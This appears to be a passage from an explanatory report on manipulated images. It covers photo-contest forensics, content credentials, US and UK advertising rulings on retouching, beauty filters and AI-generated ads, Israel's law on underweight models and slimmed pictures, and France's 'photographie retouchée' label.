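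This kind of search depends on a forger reusing real pixels, so it works less well on AI-generated figures, which need not repeat anything. In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article with diagrams from the image generator Midjourney, then retracted it within days after readers noticed an anatomically impossible rat. AI-generated gel bands would be much harder for readers to spot. Rossner's older demand for the original data is the better test for generated images, at least until forgers generate the data as well.

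### Why the comparison finds more, and what it costs

A reader sees only the published picture and has no original to compare it with. Bloggers caught Adnan Hajj because the smoke he cloned formed a repeating pattern, but removing a shadow from a plain wall leaves no such pattern. Bob Martin, a sports juror in 2015, said that much of the retouching was so good that only experts with the originals could detect it. Readers of scientific papers missed image problems too. When the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* checked its own archive, none of the papers in its first batches of corrections and retractions had drawn a complaint on PubPeer, a website where scientists criticise published work, according to The Scientist's *Journal Cleans Up Image Archives*.

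Forensic software is a poor substitute for the original file. It can reliably show whether a file came straight from a camera, but this is of little use to editors because, as Campbell pointed out, almost every published professional photograph has been legitimately processed.

Comparing an entry with its original file is much less conclusive about toning than about content. A digital camera records data that software must turn into a picture, and Campbell concluded that, strictly speaking, there is no original image. An analyst who opens a raw file sees one possible version. The bin appears in every version, but the darkness of the sky may vary. That is probably why the organisers can exclude an entry for cloning on their own authority but leave toning to a vote.

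The comparison also can't reveal problems that lie outside the file. In March 2015 World Press Photo withdrew a first prize from Giovanni Troilo's series on the Belgian city of Charleroi after learning that he had taken one of the pictures near Brussels, which comparing files would not have exposed. Two years later, when someone complained of staged scenes in another winning series, the organisers had to commission an investigator, who spent hours interviewing five people with direct knowledge of how the pictures were made.

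The best figures on staff time come from *Molecular and Cellular Biology*. Its editors examined 960 published articles and found duplicated images in about 6 per cent (The Scientist's *Study*). The 59 cases led to 41 corrections and five retractions, and the editors took no action on the rest. Resolving a problem took an average of six hours of staff time per paper after publication and about 30 minutes before it, according to *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication*.

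World Press Photo limits its workload by checking only late-round entries, but an agency can't wait for a jury to narrow the field. At five minutes a picture, checking one day's intake at ANP would take 5,000 hours. Photographers would also have to keep every original and send it on request, and seven frames from a protest may show faces that the photographer chose not to publish. An agency could check a random sample instead. If it compared a few dozen files a week, it would soon have a count of breaches, which no agency has yet published.

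### Content credentials

One way to avoid that work is to have the camera and editing software keep a record as they go. Campbell's 2014 study urged the industry to develop a verifiable "digital audit trail", according to Fast Media Magazine's summary, *The Integrity of the Image tl;dr*. Content credentials are the main attempt to build one. They are signed data attached to a file that record where it came from and how it was edited. Their technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded in 2021.

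When the photographer takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, then signs the record with a secret key stored in the camera. If the photographer later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds and signs a second record that lists the crop and refers to the first. An editor's software can then recalculate the hash, verify the signatures and check whether the keys belong to a company on a trusted list.

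This proves less than World Press Photo's comparison does. The analysts can see what changed, but the credentials list what the software recorded, and an entry such as "colour adjusted" does not show whether a background was removed. The signature also authenticates only the file. Campbell described forgers who display an altered picture on a high-resolution monitor and photograph the screen, and a camera would sign that photograph like any other. In 2025 a user found that the multiple-exposure function on Nikon's Z6III could be used to sign a picture the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates.

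The record is also easy to lose. A program that does not support the standard will usually discard the record when someone re-saves the file, or leave it attached to a picture that no longer matches the hash. A screenshot is a new file without any record of the old one. Many social media platforms strip embedded data from uploaded pictures. Some companies therefore add an invisible watermark that lets software look up the missing record if the watermark survives. Most genuine photographs have never had credentials, so an editor can conclude nothing from their absence.

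More devices now sign pictures. Leica sold the first camera with content credentials in 2023, and in 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phones began attaching them to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app. Laws that require machine-readable marks on AI-generated pictures will increase the number of marked files. Checking lags well behind. World Press Photo's procedures for 2026 accept raw files, runs of JPEGs, unedited phone pictures and film scans as originals, and none of these needs credentials. An agency that required signed files from every supplier would have to turn away most of the world's working photographers.

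The contest still prefers to look at the picture because its rules on AI depend partly on what a tool does to the image. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* bans generative fill and AI enlargement outright but allows limited use of Denoise, depending on its effect. A record that a photographer used Denoise would not show the jury whether the tool had smoothed some grain or added false texture. *The New York Times*, by contrast, bans Photoshop 2027 whatever the photographer does with it.

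## Advertising law on pictures that misrepresent a product

News agencies penalise a photographer for changing a picture even if the change misleads nobody. Advertising regulators in the United States and Britain let an advertiser retouch a picture, or fake one altogether, as long as it does not give buyers a false impression of what is for sale. The leading American case involved a prop made from sand and a sheet of plastic rather than retouching.

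### Sand on plexiglass

Colgate-Palmolive wanted television viewers to believe that its shaving cream, Rapid Shave, could soften even sandpaper. Its agency, Ted Bates, made three one-minute commercials in which someone put the cream on what looked like sandpaper and immediately shaved it clean. The surface was plexiglass with sand on it, as Chief Justice Earl Warren (1965) explained in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. Another reason for using the prop was that real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on television.

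The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered the companies to stop. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, they no longer denied misrepresenting how fast the cream worked. They still argued that the hidden plexiglass would not have been deceptive if the cream had worked as shown, because buyers care whether a product performs as it did on screen, not how the film-makers got the shot. An appeals court had twice taken roughly their side.

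The Supreme Court sided with the FTC, accepting that the commercials made three claims: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that someone had run an experiment proving it, and that the viewer was watching that experiment. The third claim was false even if the other two were true, and it could persuade people who did not trust the company's word. Warren compared it to inventing praise from a respected source, which gives buyers a false reason to believe in a product even if the product is excellent.

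The decision still allowed advertisers to use props. The FTC's first order was so broad that the agency's own lawyer told the appeals court it would be deceptive for a celebrity to praise a brand of iced tea while drinking something else. The Supreme Court upheld a narrower order, which covered only tests, experiments and demonstrations that the advertiser presented as proof. Under that order, actors in a commercial may eat mashed potato that looks like ice cream, but using the potato is deceptive if the commercial invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture for themselves.

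Applying this rule requires a judgment about what viewers will take the picture to prove. Inspecting the picture alone isn't enough, as it is when World Press Photo's analysts check whether a photographer has cloned out a bin. The appeals court thought advertisers would never be able to tell a demonstration from an ordinary commercial. Warren replied that most cases would be clear, that an advertiser in doubt could ask the FTC beforehand, and that anyone who deliberately went close to the line risked crossing it.

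### Retouched skin and lengthened lashes

The British advertising industry regulates itself on a similar principle. It set up the system in 1961, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the codes, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints. Under CAP's *Cosmetic production techniques*, guidance from April 2011, the main question is whether the retouching affects what the advertiser promises to improve. Erasing wrinkles around the eyes is likely to mislead in an advertisement for eye cream. Removing a few stray hairs is acceptable in most hair-care advertisements, but not in one for a product that tames stray hairs. Adding a disclaimer does not make a misleading picture acceptable, and is unnecessary if the picture does not mislead. Advertisers should also keep material, such as "before" pictures, that shows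 what they retouched.

Dior broke this rule with an advertisement for Diorshow mascara featuring the actress Natalie Portman. Its competitor L'Oréal complained about the advertisement in 2012, and Dior told the ASA that it had originally produced the picture for a lipstick advertisement. Digitally enhanced lashes would hardly matter to someone buying lipstick, but beside a promise of more volume "lash by lash" they looked like a result of using the mascara. The regulator advised Dior to discontinue the advertisement, according to The Rose Sheet's *U.K. Ad Regulator Tackles Issue Of Misleading “Touch-Ups” In Beauty Ads*.

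The best-known British rulings came in July 2011, after Jo Swinson, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained about magazine advertisements for two foundations from L'Oréal brands. The first, for Lancôme's Teint Miracle, showed Julia Roberts and promised that the foundation would make a complexion look "beautifully flawless and luminous". L'Oréal attributed Roberts's appearance to flattering light, soft focus and her own skin, and sent red-carpet photographs of her as evidence. It also sent consumer test scores and laboratory pictures of people before and after they used the foundation. The ASA accepted that the product could improve skin. But L'Oréal only described its retouching and did not show how the retouching had changed the final picture, so the ASA could not conclude that the picture was accurate and upheld the complaint.

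In the second, Maybelline promised that The Eraser would conceal dark circles and fine lines. The picture divided Christy Turlington's face into blocks, some with foundation and some without. L'Oréal admitted lightening her skin, reducing the shadows around her eyes, smoothing her lips and darkening her eyebrows, but said that some lines were still visible where she wore the product. The ASA agreed, but objected that the company had retouched the area around her left eye, where the text drew particular attention to the foundation's effect, and had not provided enough information to show that the contrast between the blocks was genuine. Small print calling the picture an "Illustrated effect" did not change the decision. The ASA ordered that neither advertisement appear again in the same form.

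L'Oréal lost both cases because it could not prove that its pictures were accurate. The advertiser had to explain its own picture, so the ASA did not have to detect any retouching. This makes enforcement much easier. It also means an upheld complaint does not establish that a product worked less well than the picture suggested.

The ASA allowed some retouched pictures. L'Oréal admitted lengthening individual lashes in a Lancôme mascara advertisement to create an even line and replacing damaged or missing ones, but said it had not made them thicker. The ASA did not uphold the complaint. In February 2012 it considered two retouched L'Oréal anti-ageing advertisements together and barred only one, according to The Rose Sheet's *ASA Rulings Help Clarify Acceptable Vs. Misleading Post-Production Ad Work* (2012). The ASA found that L'Oréal had not misrepresented the actress Rachel Weisz's wrinkles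 in the barred picture, but objected that the company had made her complexion look smoother and more even, according to ABC News' *British Ban Airbrushed Rachel Weisz Skincare Ad* (2012).

American advertisers have a similar self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division (NAD). In December 2011 it ruled on a CoverGirl mascara advertisement in which Procter & Gamble (P&G) promised "2X more volume" than bare lashes. The company had printed "lashes enhanced in post-production" beneath a photograph of a celebrity with long lashes. P&G withdrew the claims and the photograph as soon as the NAD inquired, so it never had to prove the "2X" claim. The NAD called the withdrawal necessary because advertisers must not enhance product demonstrations (*NAD Finds P&G Acted Properly in Discontinuing Mascara Advertising Featuring Post-Production Enhancements*, 2011). Its director, Andrea Levine, told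 The Daily Edge that an advertiser could not demonstrate a cosmetic with a photograph and then add, in tiny type, "okay, not really".

An advertiser can comply with a label law by printing a notice like P&G's, but under a law against deception, P&G's notice was closer to an admission that the ad was misleading, because it disclosed that the lashes did not show what the mascara could do.

### Filters and AI-generated pictures

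Filters in phone apps retouch faces automatically, often during filming. CAP wrote its guidance before social media had beauty filters, but the ASA applied the same principles in two rulings in February 2021. In the first, Skinny Tan had reposted Instagram stories by the influencer Elly Norris, who praised its fake tan while using a filter called "Perfect Tan". The company said it had not paid her and that she had made no claim about the visual effect. The ASA held that viewers would attribute her skin colour to the product. The filter darkened skin significantly, so the advertisement exaggerated what the tan could do.

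In the second case, the influencer Cinzia Baylis-Zullo used a filter when she filmed herself applying Tanologist face drops. The company replied that the filter was irrelevant because the video showed how to apply the product and the tan had not yet developed. But Baylis-Zullo had said that she usually woke up "with a beautiful glow", which implied that she was already a regular user. The filter's name was visible throughout the video, and some viewers might have recognised it, but the ASA found that this did not change the overall impression. It upheld both complaints but said that filters in advertisements were not inherently a problem.

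The rule against misrepresenting a product worked just as well when the pictures may have been AI-generated. In January 2026 WiggyDog advertised a robot puppy on Facebook with videos of puppies that climbed out of a box, wagged their tails and licked people's hands. Twenty-two people complained. The ASA described the animals as "real and/or AI-generated" and did not determine which, because neither would have been the toy. WiggyDog offered no evidence that its product looked or behaved like a dog, and the regulator upheld the complaints on 25 March. When ITV News bought one, it could only squeak and move backwards and forwards, according to STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled*.

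Jessica Tye of the ASA told ITV News that the case showed the existing rules were "fit for purpose" and that the regulator did not need AI-specific ones. She was right about the rules' wording, since the ASA applied its ordinary rules on misleading claims, exaggeration and evidence, as it had with magazine advertisements in 2011. The label law in the swimsuit example, by contrast, did not cover the AI-generated woman.

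In September 2026 the ASA banned a TikTok advertisement for the betting company Midnite because an AI-generated man in it looked under 25. The affiliate that made the advertisement had argued that the man had no age because he was not real, according to Tupikova's (2026) *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*. The age rule protects young people rather than buyers, but it also still worked for AI-generated images because the regulator considered the impression the picture gave.

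The advertising rules covered Henry's Boots, but they were hard to enforce against an unidentified seller. On Facebook and its own website, the shop told the story of a shoemaker closing his workshop after more than 30 years, with pictures of him at work that appeared to be AI-generated. Whoever ran the shop had published no address and never replied to the ASA. In 2025 the regulator upheld its own challenge against "Person(s) unknown", told them not to do it again and referred the matter to CAP's compliance team. L'Oréal had a reputation to protect and a British office that answered letters. A seller with neither may be able to get around a ban by changing its name, and image generators make it easy to produce pictures for another invented story.

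A ban may also not be enough to help buyers. By the time of the ruling, the WiggyDog advertisement had stopped running, and some people who had bought the toy from various websites were still trying to get their money back.

Published figures do not show how common such advertising is. ASA and CAP say they assessed "a growing number" of complaints about AI-generated content in 2025, but do not say how many. They resolved more than 40,000 complaints in total that year, about 25,397 advertisements. Few complaints lead to a formal ruling, and the ASA published 280 rulings in 2024, according to Mondaq. Several of its rulings on AI were not about misleading buyers. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, describes one against an app that offered to generate a video of the user kissing a celebrity, which the ASA found harmful and offensive.

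The British codes do not require advertisers to disclose that they used AI. The Advertising Association's voluntary 2026 guide suggests that, when deciding whether to disclose it, they consider if the content could mislead a reasonable consumer or affect a purchase, according to RPC's *The Advertising Association’s 2026 GenAI guide*. That test is still based on deception, whereas New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers whether or not they mislead anyone about the product.

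### Body image

Swinson's main worry in 2011 was how the retouched pictures affected women, rather than the money they might waste on foundation. She said the pictures created a false impression of beauty and put pressure on women who compared themselves with them, according to The Irish Times' *Make-up ads featuring Julia Roberts and Christy Turlington 'misleading'*. The ASA decided only whether the pictures exaggerated what the foundations could do.

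She won, but the rule covers the harm she feared only when the picture also makes a false claim about a product. Cosmetics Business' *How brands fall foul of the UK's Advertising Standards Authority* reported the ASA's explanation that airbrushing out a model's fine lines does not matter in a lipstick advertisement. The same retouching could break the rules in an advertisement for eye cream, though a teenager comparing her own skin with the model's would see the same face in both. Similarly, the swimsuit company could narrow its model's waist as long as the poster did not suggest that the swimsuit had done it.

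Unretouched pictures can also harm readers, and a rule against misleading pictures does not prevent this. L'Oréal defended the Lancôme advertisement partly by saying that Julia Roberts really does have beautiful skin. If it had proved that the picture was accurate, the ASA would have had no reason to object, even if the picture made readers unhappy.

Supporters of the 2021 filter rulings hoped they would also improve body image. A campaigner quoted by Truth in Advertising predicted that a "prolific" number of people would stop comparing themselves with advertisements that nobody could match without a filter. The ASA itself linked the rulings to negative body image, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *ASA bans misleading use of filters on social media beauty posts*. The rulings may have helped, but an influencer barred from using "Perfect Tan" to sell fake tan may still use it to sell shoes.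 For this reason, Israel, France and Norway chose rules that apply when the body has been edited.

All this shows that a rule against deception is a poor substitute for a rule on body image, but not that the original forecast, that buyers would get less than the picture promised, was wrong. The harm was plain for the robot puppy. The evidence is thinner for mascara, and Dior argued that the absence of consumer complaints showed that nobody had expected too much. But a buyer whose lashes still look ordinary may blame her lashes instead of the mascara, and so not complain. The best evidence is a survey by L'Oréal, which told the NAD in 2013 that consumers did not take glamorous mascara pictures literally. The survey, which the NAD considered reliable, found that consumers did take a performance message from the picture (National Advertising Division, *NAD Finds L'Oreal Can Support Mascara Performance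 Claims*, 2013). This shows that pictures can mislead, but not how many people bought the mascara because of one.

### What advertisers did next

L'Oréal drew criticism in 2007 for a mascara commercial in which Penélope Cruz wore false lashes, according to National Law Review's *About Face*. The July 2011 rulings on its Roberts and Turlington advertisements did not stop L'Oréal from facing another over a Weisz advertisement seven months later, although it may have prepared that campaign before July.

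L'Oréal was better prepared in 2018, when a viewer complained that it had enhanced the lashes in a Maybelline commercial. It produced a signed declaration from the make-up artist that she had used only the mascara and no inserts, and said that nobody had retouched the lashes. The ASA rejected the complaint. This one case does not show whether L'Oréal had stopped enhancing lashes in such advertisements or had become more careful about paperwork.

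In 2013, less than two years after the CoverGirl case, the NAD found that another P&G mascara advertisement in the United States used artificial lash inserts rather than digital retouching. P&G agreed to stop using inserts beside measured claims or to disclose them prominently, according to National Advertising Division's *NAD Finds P&G Can Support Mascara Performance Claims* (2013). L'Oréal appealed against a similar recommendation, and in 2014 a review board broadly allowed inserts with proper disclaimers, according to The Rose Sheet's *L’Oreal Win In UK Ad Forum May Be Best Promotion*. Both regulators covered false lashes as well as software, so advertisers gained little by switching, but the American board gave them more room to explain an enhanced picture in words.

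Competitors have a commercial reason to watch each other's advertising. L'Oréal reported Dior, and P&G challenged L'Oréal's mascara pictures in 2013. Tanning influencers are less likely to be challenged by rivals with legal departments. The British cosmetics trade body, CTPA, told its members about the 2021 filter ruling, yet in February 2023 the ASA upheld another filter complaint, about Charlotte Dawson's posts for her own tanning range. She had used a filter called "Golden Shine", and according to the ASA, her side said viewers would realise the sparkles came from it.

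These cases do not show whether retouching became rarer, because they include only advertisements that somebody noticed and challenged. Companies amended or removed 22,383 advertisements in 2025 after action by the ASA and CAP, but that total does not show it either, because it covers every kind of breach. The regulator has measured how often influencers disclose advertising. When it checked their posts in 2021, 35 per cent of the advertisements among them were properly labelled as advertisements. In its next study, which also covered TikTok, the figure was 57 per cent. ASA and CAP give no equivalent figure for misleading retouching, which is harder to measure because anyone can see that "#ad" is missing, but detecting a smoothed cheek requires the original file.

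## Israel's law on thin models and slimmed pictures

On 19 March 2012 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed the Law for Restricting Weight in the Modeling Industry, which took effect on 1 January 2013. Israel was the first country to use legislation about models to fight eating disorders. The law regulated the bodies themselves, whereas British regulators could act on a slimmed body only if the picture also exaggerated what a product did.

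The campaign began with Adi Barkan, a fashion photographer whose friend, a model with anorexia, died in 2007 weighing 60 pounds (27 kilograms), according to Israel Hayom's *Israel's 'Photoshop law' declares war on 'silent plague of eating disorders'*. Rachel Adatto, a physician and Knesset member, drafted the bill with Danny Danon, from a rival party, The Times of Israel (2013) reported.

### Certificates and notices

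The law gives advertisers and their agencies two duties. The first is to use only models whom a doctor has examined in the three months before the shoot and certified as not underweight. Adults count as underweight if their body mass index, which is their weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, is below 18.5. A woman who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 56 kilograms has an index of 18.3, so she may not appear, but she could at 57 kilograms. Teenagers have lower limits, starting at 16 for thirteen-year-olds.

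Under the second duty, if anyone has used graphic editing to narrow a person's body, the advertisement must say so in a prominently placed notice covering at least 7 per cent of its area. On a poster two metres by three, the notice would be about 60 by 70 centimetres. The agency must also keep the original photographs for as long as somebody could sue over the advertisement, so in principle an inspector could compare them with the published version, as World Press Photo's analysts do.

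Both duties apply only to advertisements, which leaves out fashion shows and magazines' own fashion pages. Advertisements plainly meant for audiences outside Israel are exempt, as are some non-commercial ones that serve the public interest. Smoothing a model's skin does not require a notice.

### The forecast

The bill's sponsors wrote in its explanatory notes that they aimed to reduce the effect of very thin people in advertising on "the creation of a low body image and the development of eating disorders". Adatto told a Knesset committee that science had proved the link between advertising, body image and eating disorders. She described teenage girls who look at a slender model and decide they want to be like her.

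David Yeshayahu, representing the modelling agency Yuli, told the committee he saw no direct link to eating disorders and pointed to psychological problems and trouble at home. Adatto accepted that eating disorders have several causes but said researchers and clinicians all agreed that media messages were the most prominent trigger. *שקר החן והבל הפוטושופ* ("Charm is deceitful and Photoshop is vain"), a law lecturer's review of the law after ten years, recounts both sides (Hildesheimer, 2023).

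The research did not support Adatto's certainty. *Implementation and Enforcement of the Law for Restricting Weight* (Gutreich, 2017), a report by the Knesset's research centre, reviewed the studies and found that the media were a risk factor, with more influence on adolescents than on older viewers. But researchers had struggled to establish that media exposure caused eating disorders. According to the Law Library of Congress' *A Matter of Size* (2012), the psychiatrist B. Timothy Walsh praised the law but doubted that it would reduce clinical eating disorders, as opposed to unhealthy dieting.

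Even if thin models make some viewers ill, a law on Israeli advertisements might not help much. The anthropologist Gooldin said it might have no measurable effect, because Israeli teenagers also follow international media (Bangor Daily News' *New Israeli law bans underweight models in ads* (2012)).

### How the penalties disappeared

Adatto's first bill, in 2010, was much harsher than the law that the Knesset passed two years later.

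| Stage | Underweight models | Digitally slimmed pictures | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of 2010 | Ban on employing them or showing them in advertisements | Ban | Criminal fine |
| First reading, 2011 | Ban on employing them | Notice required | Class actions |
| Law of 2012 | Certificate required for advertisements | Notice required | None |

Adatto told the committee that she had given up the ban on slimming pictures after negotiating with the Minister of Industry, Trade and Employment. She later co-wrote an account of the bill's progress with Yael Latzer, the eating disorder specialist who had advised her. That account, *Addressing eating disorders through legislation* (Latzer, Adatto and Neumark-Sztainer, 2022), reports that the ministers who vet bills for the government asked her to remove the enforcement provisions. The bill lost the option of a class action between its first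 and final readings.

Gutreich found no debate in the minutes of the Knesset and its committee on whether the law should have sanctions, although people had raised the question in background talks. The public record therefore does not explain why members passed the law without any. Someone harmed by a breach could still sue under general civil law, and a court could order an advertiser to comply, but someone would need the money and patience to bring a case. The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, warned just before the law took effect that the government would have to supervise it more closely.

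### What the Knesset's researchers found

Nobody supervised enforcement of the law. The law made the Minister of Industry, Trade and Employment responsible, but the ministry, since renamed the Ministry of Economy and Industry, told Gutreich that it had never appointed anyone to take charge of enforcement. It said it could not enforce the law because its labour inspectors had moved to the welfare ministry. Gutreich pointed out that they had moved only in July 2016, three and a half years after the law took effect.

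The Ministry of Economy also argued that a law meant to prevent illness belonged with another ministry. The Ministry of Health replied that the matter was commercial and suggested that the Ministry of Economy send a team to make surprise visits to fashion shoots. The welfare ministry, which now had the inspectors, said the law belonged to the Ministry of Economy. The minister was also supposed to write regulations on the wording of the certificate, the look of the notice and how doctors measured the index, but the Knesset committee that had to approve them had never received any.

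Gutreich then looked for signs that advertisers were obeying the law anyway. Students at a law clinic in Herzliya had checked the catalogues and websites of dozens of companies that sold clothes in Israel. They found only one notice, in small letters at the bottom of a website, and it did not meet the law's requirements. The publisher of *Yediot Aharonot*, a large daily newspaper, checked a sample of its papers and found no notices, and its advertising staff could not remember any from the previous year. The head of the Jerusalem Post group called such notices rare, and a third publisher had no data.

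The broadcasting regulator, the Second Authority for Television and Radio, had received 11 petitions from the public about seven advertisements. It checked the models' certificates or whether the pictures had been edited, and concluded that all seven advertisements complied. Gutreich could not establish how it had made those checks. The Ministry of Economy, which did not consider the law its responsibility, had received no complaints.

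### Why a missing notice proves nothing

The students' search does not prove that almost every company was breaking the law. An advertisement without a notice may show a woman who is naturally that slim, or the company may have stopped slimming models in its pictures to avoid giving 7 per cent of the poster to a notice. Only the original photographs could show whether a picture had been slimmed, and no official was asking for them.

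The students may also have hoped to find breaches. In Simply You's *The Legal Roles*, Barkan's campaign names a clinic at the same college as its partner in getting the law enforced.

The certificates are better evidence of compliance than the notices, because an advertiser needs a certificate for every model but a notice only for a slimmed picture. The Bangor Daily News put the number of professional models in Israel at about 300. Since a certificate covers only three months, 300 models working all year would need about 1,200 certificates. Yet the Israeli Medical Association's family doctors did not know of any colleague whom a model had asked for one. Le'umit, one of the four health funds that provide Israelis with medical care, found no doctor who remembered a request, and the other three had no figures. The head of Yuli said that clients had asked for certificates when the law was new,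 but that almost none still did.

Some models may have gotten their certificates from private doctors, as the law allows. Even so, the agency's account strongly suggests that most advertisers were ignoring the first duty, and there is little reason to think they were more careful about the second. Barkan drew the same conclusion in Reuters' *Israel Targets Fashion Industry Over Underweight Models*: "So you continue using skinny girls and no one cares."

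### The case for the law

Adatto told the committee that the law's value lay partly in the public discussion it provoked, and she never claimed that it would end eating disorders. Latzer and colleagues argued that it had succeeded in provoking that discussion. They saw it as the first formal recognition that eating disorders are a public health problem rather than a private difficulty, and thought it encouraged other governments to act. France adopted similar duties with penalties. The Israeli Association of Eating Disorders told Gutreich that awareness had risen, and that people sometimes got posters taken down by complaining to their municipality.

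These witnesses had helped write the law or had supported it, but Hildesheimer, who considers the law a failure by its results, also credits it with making the public more aware of the harm. None of them offered a survey of what Israelis thought before and after the law. Latzer and colleagues acknowledged that the law lacked enforcement and that its effects on young women still needed study.

The sponsors also answered the complaint that the law restricted livelihoods by arguing that it affected a handful of models, whereas doing nothing would harm a whole generation of girls. That comparison works only if the law protects those girls. If advertisers ignore it, the girls gain nothing, and the only people likely to lose work are models whose clients do ask for a certificate.

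### Objections from lawyers and doctors

Israel's Justice Ministry was uneasy about restricting the right to choose one's work, which has constitutional protection there. The ministry also said that nobody had shown that the law's methods would achieve its aim, according to the legal critique *מפרסמים ופרסומאים כמעוולים המוניים* (2012) ("Advertisers and advertising agents as mass wrongdoers"). In the United States, the law professor Jonathan Turley objected that such rules limit the free expression of models and photographers.

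Hildesheimer objects that a law supposedly aimed at an industry puts most of its burden on the models. It treats a woman who is ill the same as one who is healthy but naturally thin. Meanwhile, an advertiser may hire a heavier model, digitally slim her until she looks thinner than either woman, and publish the picture with a notice, so viewers would still see the same thin ideal. Hildesheimer proposes replacing the weight limit with a test of whether a model is healthy enough to work.

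Many doctors also want a better test. Critics told the Knesset that the body mass index ignores muscle and fitness, and that a model can cheat by drinking water before the weighing or putting weights in her pockets. Specialists in adolescent medicine wanted the examination no more than two weeks before the shoot, because people with eating disorders can lose many kilograms quickly. Yuli wanted fewer but more thorough examinations, once or twice a year.

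Another objection is that the notices would not work even if advertisers printed them. One legal scholar whom Gutreich cites compared them with the health warnings on cigarettes, which under international rules should cover at least 30 per cent of the packet. The warnings also name a danger, whereas the Israeli notice mentions only the editing and has to compete with a colourful photograph of an attractive person. It would take experiments to find out whether such notices help viewers, because so few people in Israel ever saw one.

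### Attempts to add penalties

In March 2016 Nurit Koren and 42 other members of the 120-seat Knesset proposed a bill to impose fines and require doctors to examine models in person. Gutreich noted that the bill did not settle which ministry should enforce the law. The bill failed at the preliminary stage, according to Latzer and colleagues.

In October 2021, Limor Magen Telem and six colleagues tried again with a supervision and enforcement bill in the Knesset. They wrote in its notes that the law had not achieved its goal because it had no named enforcer, no sanctions and no means of monitoring. The bill would have required the minister to appoint inspectors with power to enter workplaces and demand documents. It would have made breaking the law a criminal offence and allowed personal fines for managers who did not try to prevent breaches. The fines, which Israel Hayom put in the tens or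 even hundreds of thousands of shekels, would have paid for preventing and treating eating disorders.

A committee of ministers approved the bill in February 2022, but it did not become law in that Knesset. In 2023 Ron Katz, a member of the next Knesset, introduced a bill with the same title and the same plan for inspectors.

A former patient who had suffered from severe anorexia for more than 15 years took another route. Her lawyer filed a class action claiming that media messages had helped to cause and prolong her illness. The case was still pending in January 2022, when Latzer and colleagues published their account and called the suit the only existing means of enforcing the law. Winning would be difficult because she would have to prove in court the causal link that researchers had struggled to establish.

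### Eating disorders since 2013

Nobody knows how common eating disorders were in Israel when the law took effect, so the change since then cannot be measured. *Israelis pose a no-skinny-models plan to target eating disorders* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) gave a figure of up to 2 per cent of girls aged 14 to 18. Latzer and colleagues cite a 2016 Knesset estimate of 6 to 8 per cent of girls and women aged 15 to 24. The two estimates cannot be compared directly because they cover different ages and came from different sources. A 2022 Knesset report, cited by Hildesheimer, found that the country still had no reliable figures, partly because many cases go unreported.

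Records show that treatment for eating disorders rose sharply, but only from 2020. *The Impact of Recent Collective Trauma in Israel on Eating Disorders* (Latzer and Stein, 2026) describes a hospital study in which a children's department admitted 94 adolescents with anorexia in the first year of the pandemic, compared with a yearly average of about 45 from 2015 to 2019. Clalit, the largest health fund, reported that requests for treatment rose by between 20 and 100 per cent in 2020, depending on the service. Clinicians believe that referrals have risen again since the war began in October 2023, but nobody has yet collected systematic data.

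These figures are very weak evidence of the law's effect. Latzer and Stein attribute the increases to the pandemic and the war, and other countries also reported more symptoms during the pandemic. The hospital's comparison starts in 2015, two years after the law took effect, so it includes no data from before the law. Admissions and requests also measure how many people seek help, not how many are ill. If the law made parents more alert to eating disorders, as its sponsors believe, it could have raised these numbers while doing good.

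The figures do not refute the sponsors' forecast either. Thin models in advertisements may well contribute to eating disorders, but few advertisers seem to have followed the law, so its results cannot show whether removing such models helps. Magen Telem's bill would have required the minister to report to the Knesset every year on inspections, indictments and convictions, but not on the number of people with eating disorders.

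## France's and Norway's labels on retouched advertising

The French and Norwegian labelling laws carry penalties, which Israel's never had. France requires a label when an advertiser changes the outline of a model's body, while Norway requires one even when an advertiser only erases a pimple.

### France: thinner or thicker

French Business Law's *Article L2133-2 of the French Public Health Code* gives the wording of the French rule, which comes from a health law of 26 January 2016. A commercial photograph must carry the words "photographie retouchée" ("retouched photograph") if someone has used image-processing software to make a model's figure thinner or thicker. An advertiser that leaves the words off can be fined €37,500, or up to 30 per cent of its spending on advertising, so a fashion house that had spent €1 million could owe €300,000.

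The article left the details to a government decree, but was to take effect by 1 January 2017 at the latest. The decree appeared only in May 2017 and applied from 1 October, so law firms gave different start dates for the duty. Lewis Silkin's *Voulez-vous retoucher moi?* (2017) gave the beginning of the year, while CMS's *La mention «photographie retouchée» obligatoire à partir du 1er octobre 2017*, written for French advertisers, gave October.

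The French government wanted to keep people from absorbing idealised and dangerous images of the body, especially very thin ones, and so to help prevent eating disorders. The sponsors of Israel's law had made much the same forecast about such images. The French rule also covers retouching that makes a model look thicker, which fits this aim awkwardly. An advertiser that fills out a gaunt model to hide her ribs must use the same label as one that slims a healthy model, although the filled-out picture shows less of the thinness the government feared.

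The French rule requires no label for changes that leave the silhouette alone, such as thicker hair or larger eyes. None of the retouching that L'Oréal admitted in its advertisement with Christy Turlington would have needed one. The decree lists posters, websites, the press, direct mail and printed advertising matter. The list is open-ended, because it begins with "notably", but CMS pointed out that it does not include television. The article itself mentions only photographs, so a company that slims an actress in a commercial can probably leave the label off.

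The French label must be accessible, easy to read and clearly distinct from the advertising message. The decree otherwise refers advertisers to the good practice of their profession, including the rules of its self-regulator, the ARPP. It sets no minimum size, whereas an Israeli notice has to fill 7 per cent of the advertisement. Advertisers must also find out whether the pictures they buy, directly or through intermediaries, show altered models. A brand may therefore have to check with its agency, the photographer and the freelance retoucher.

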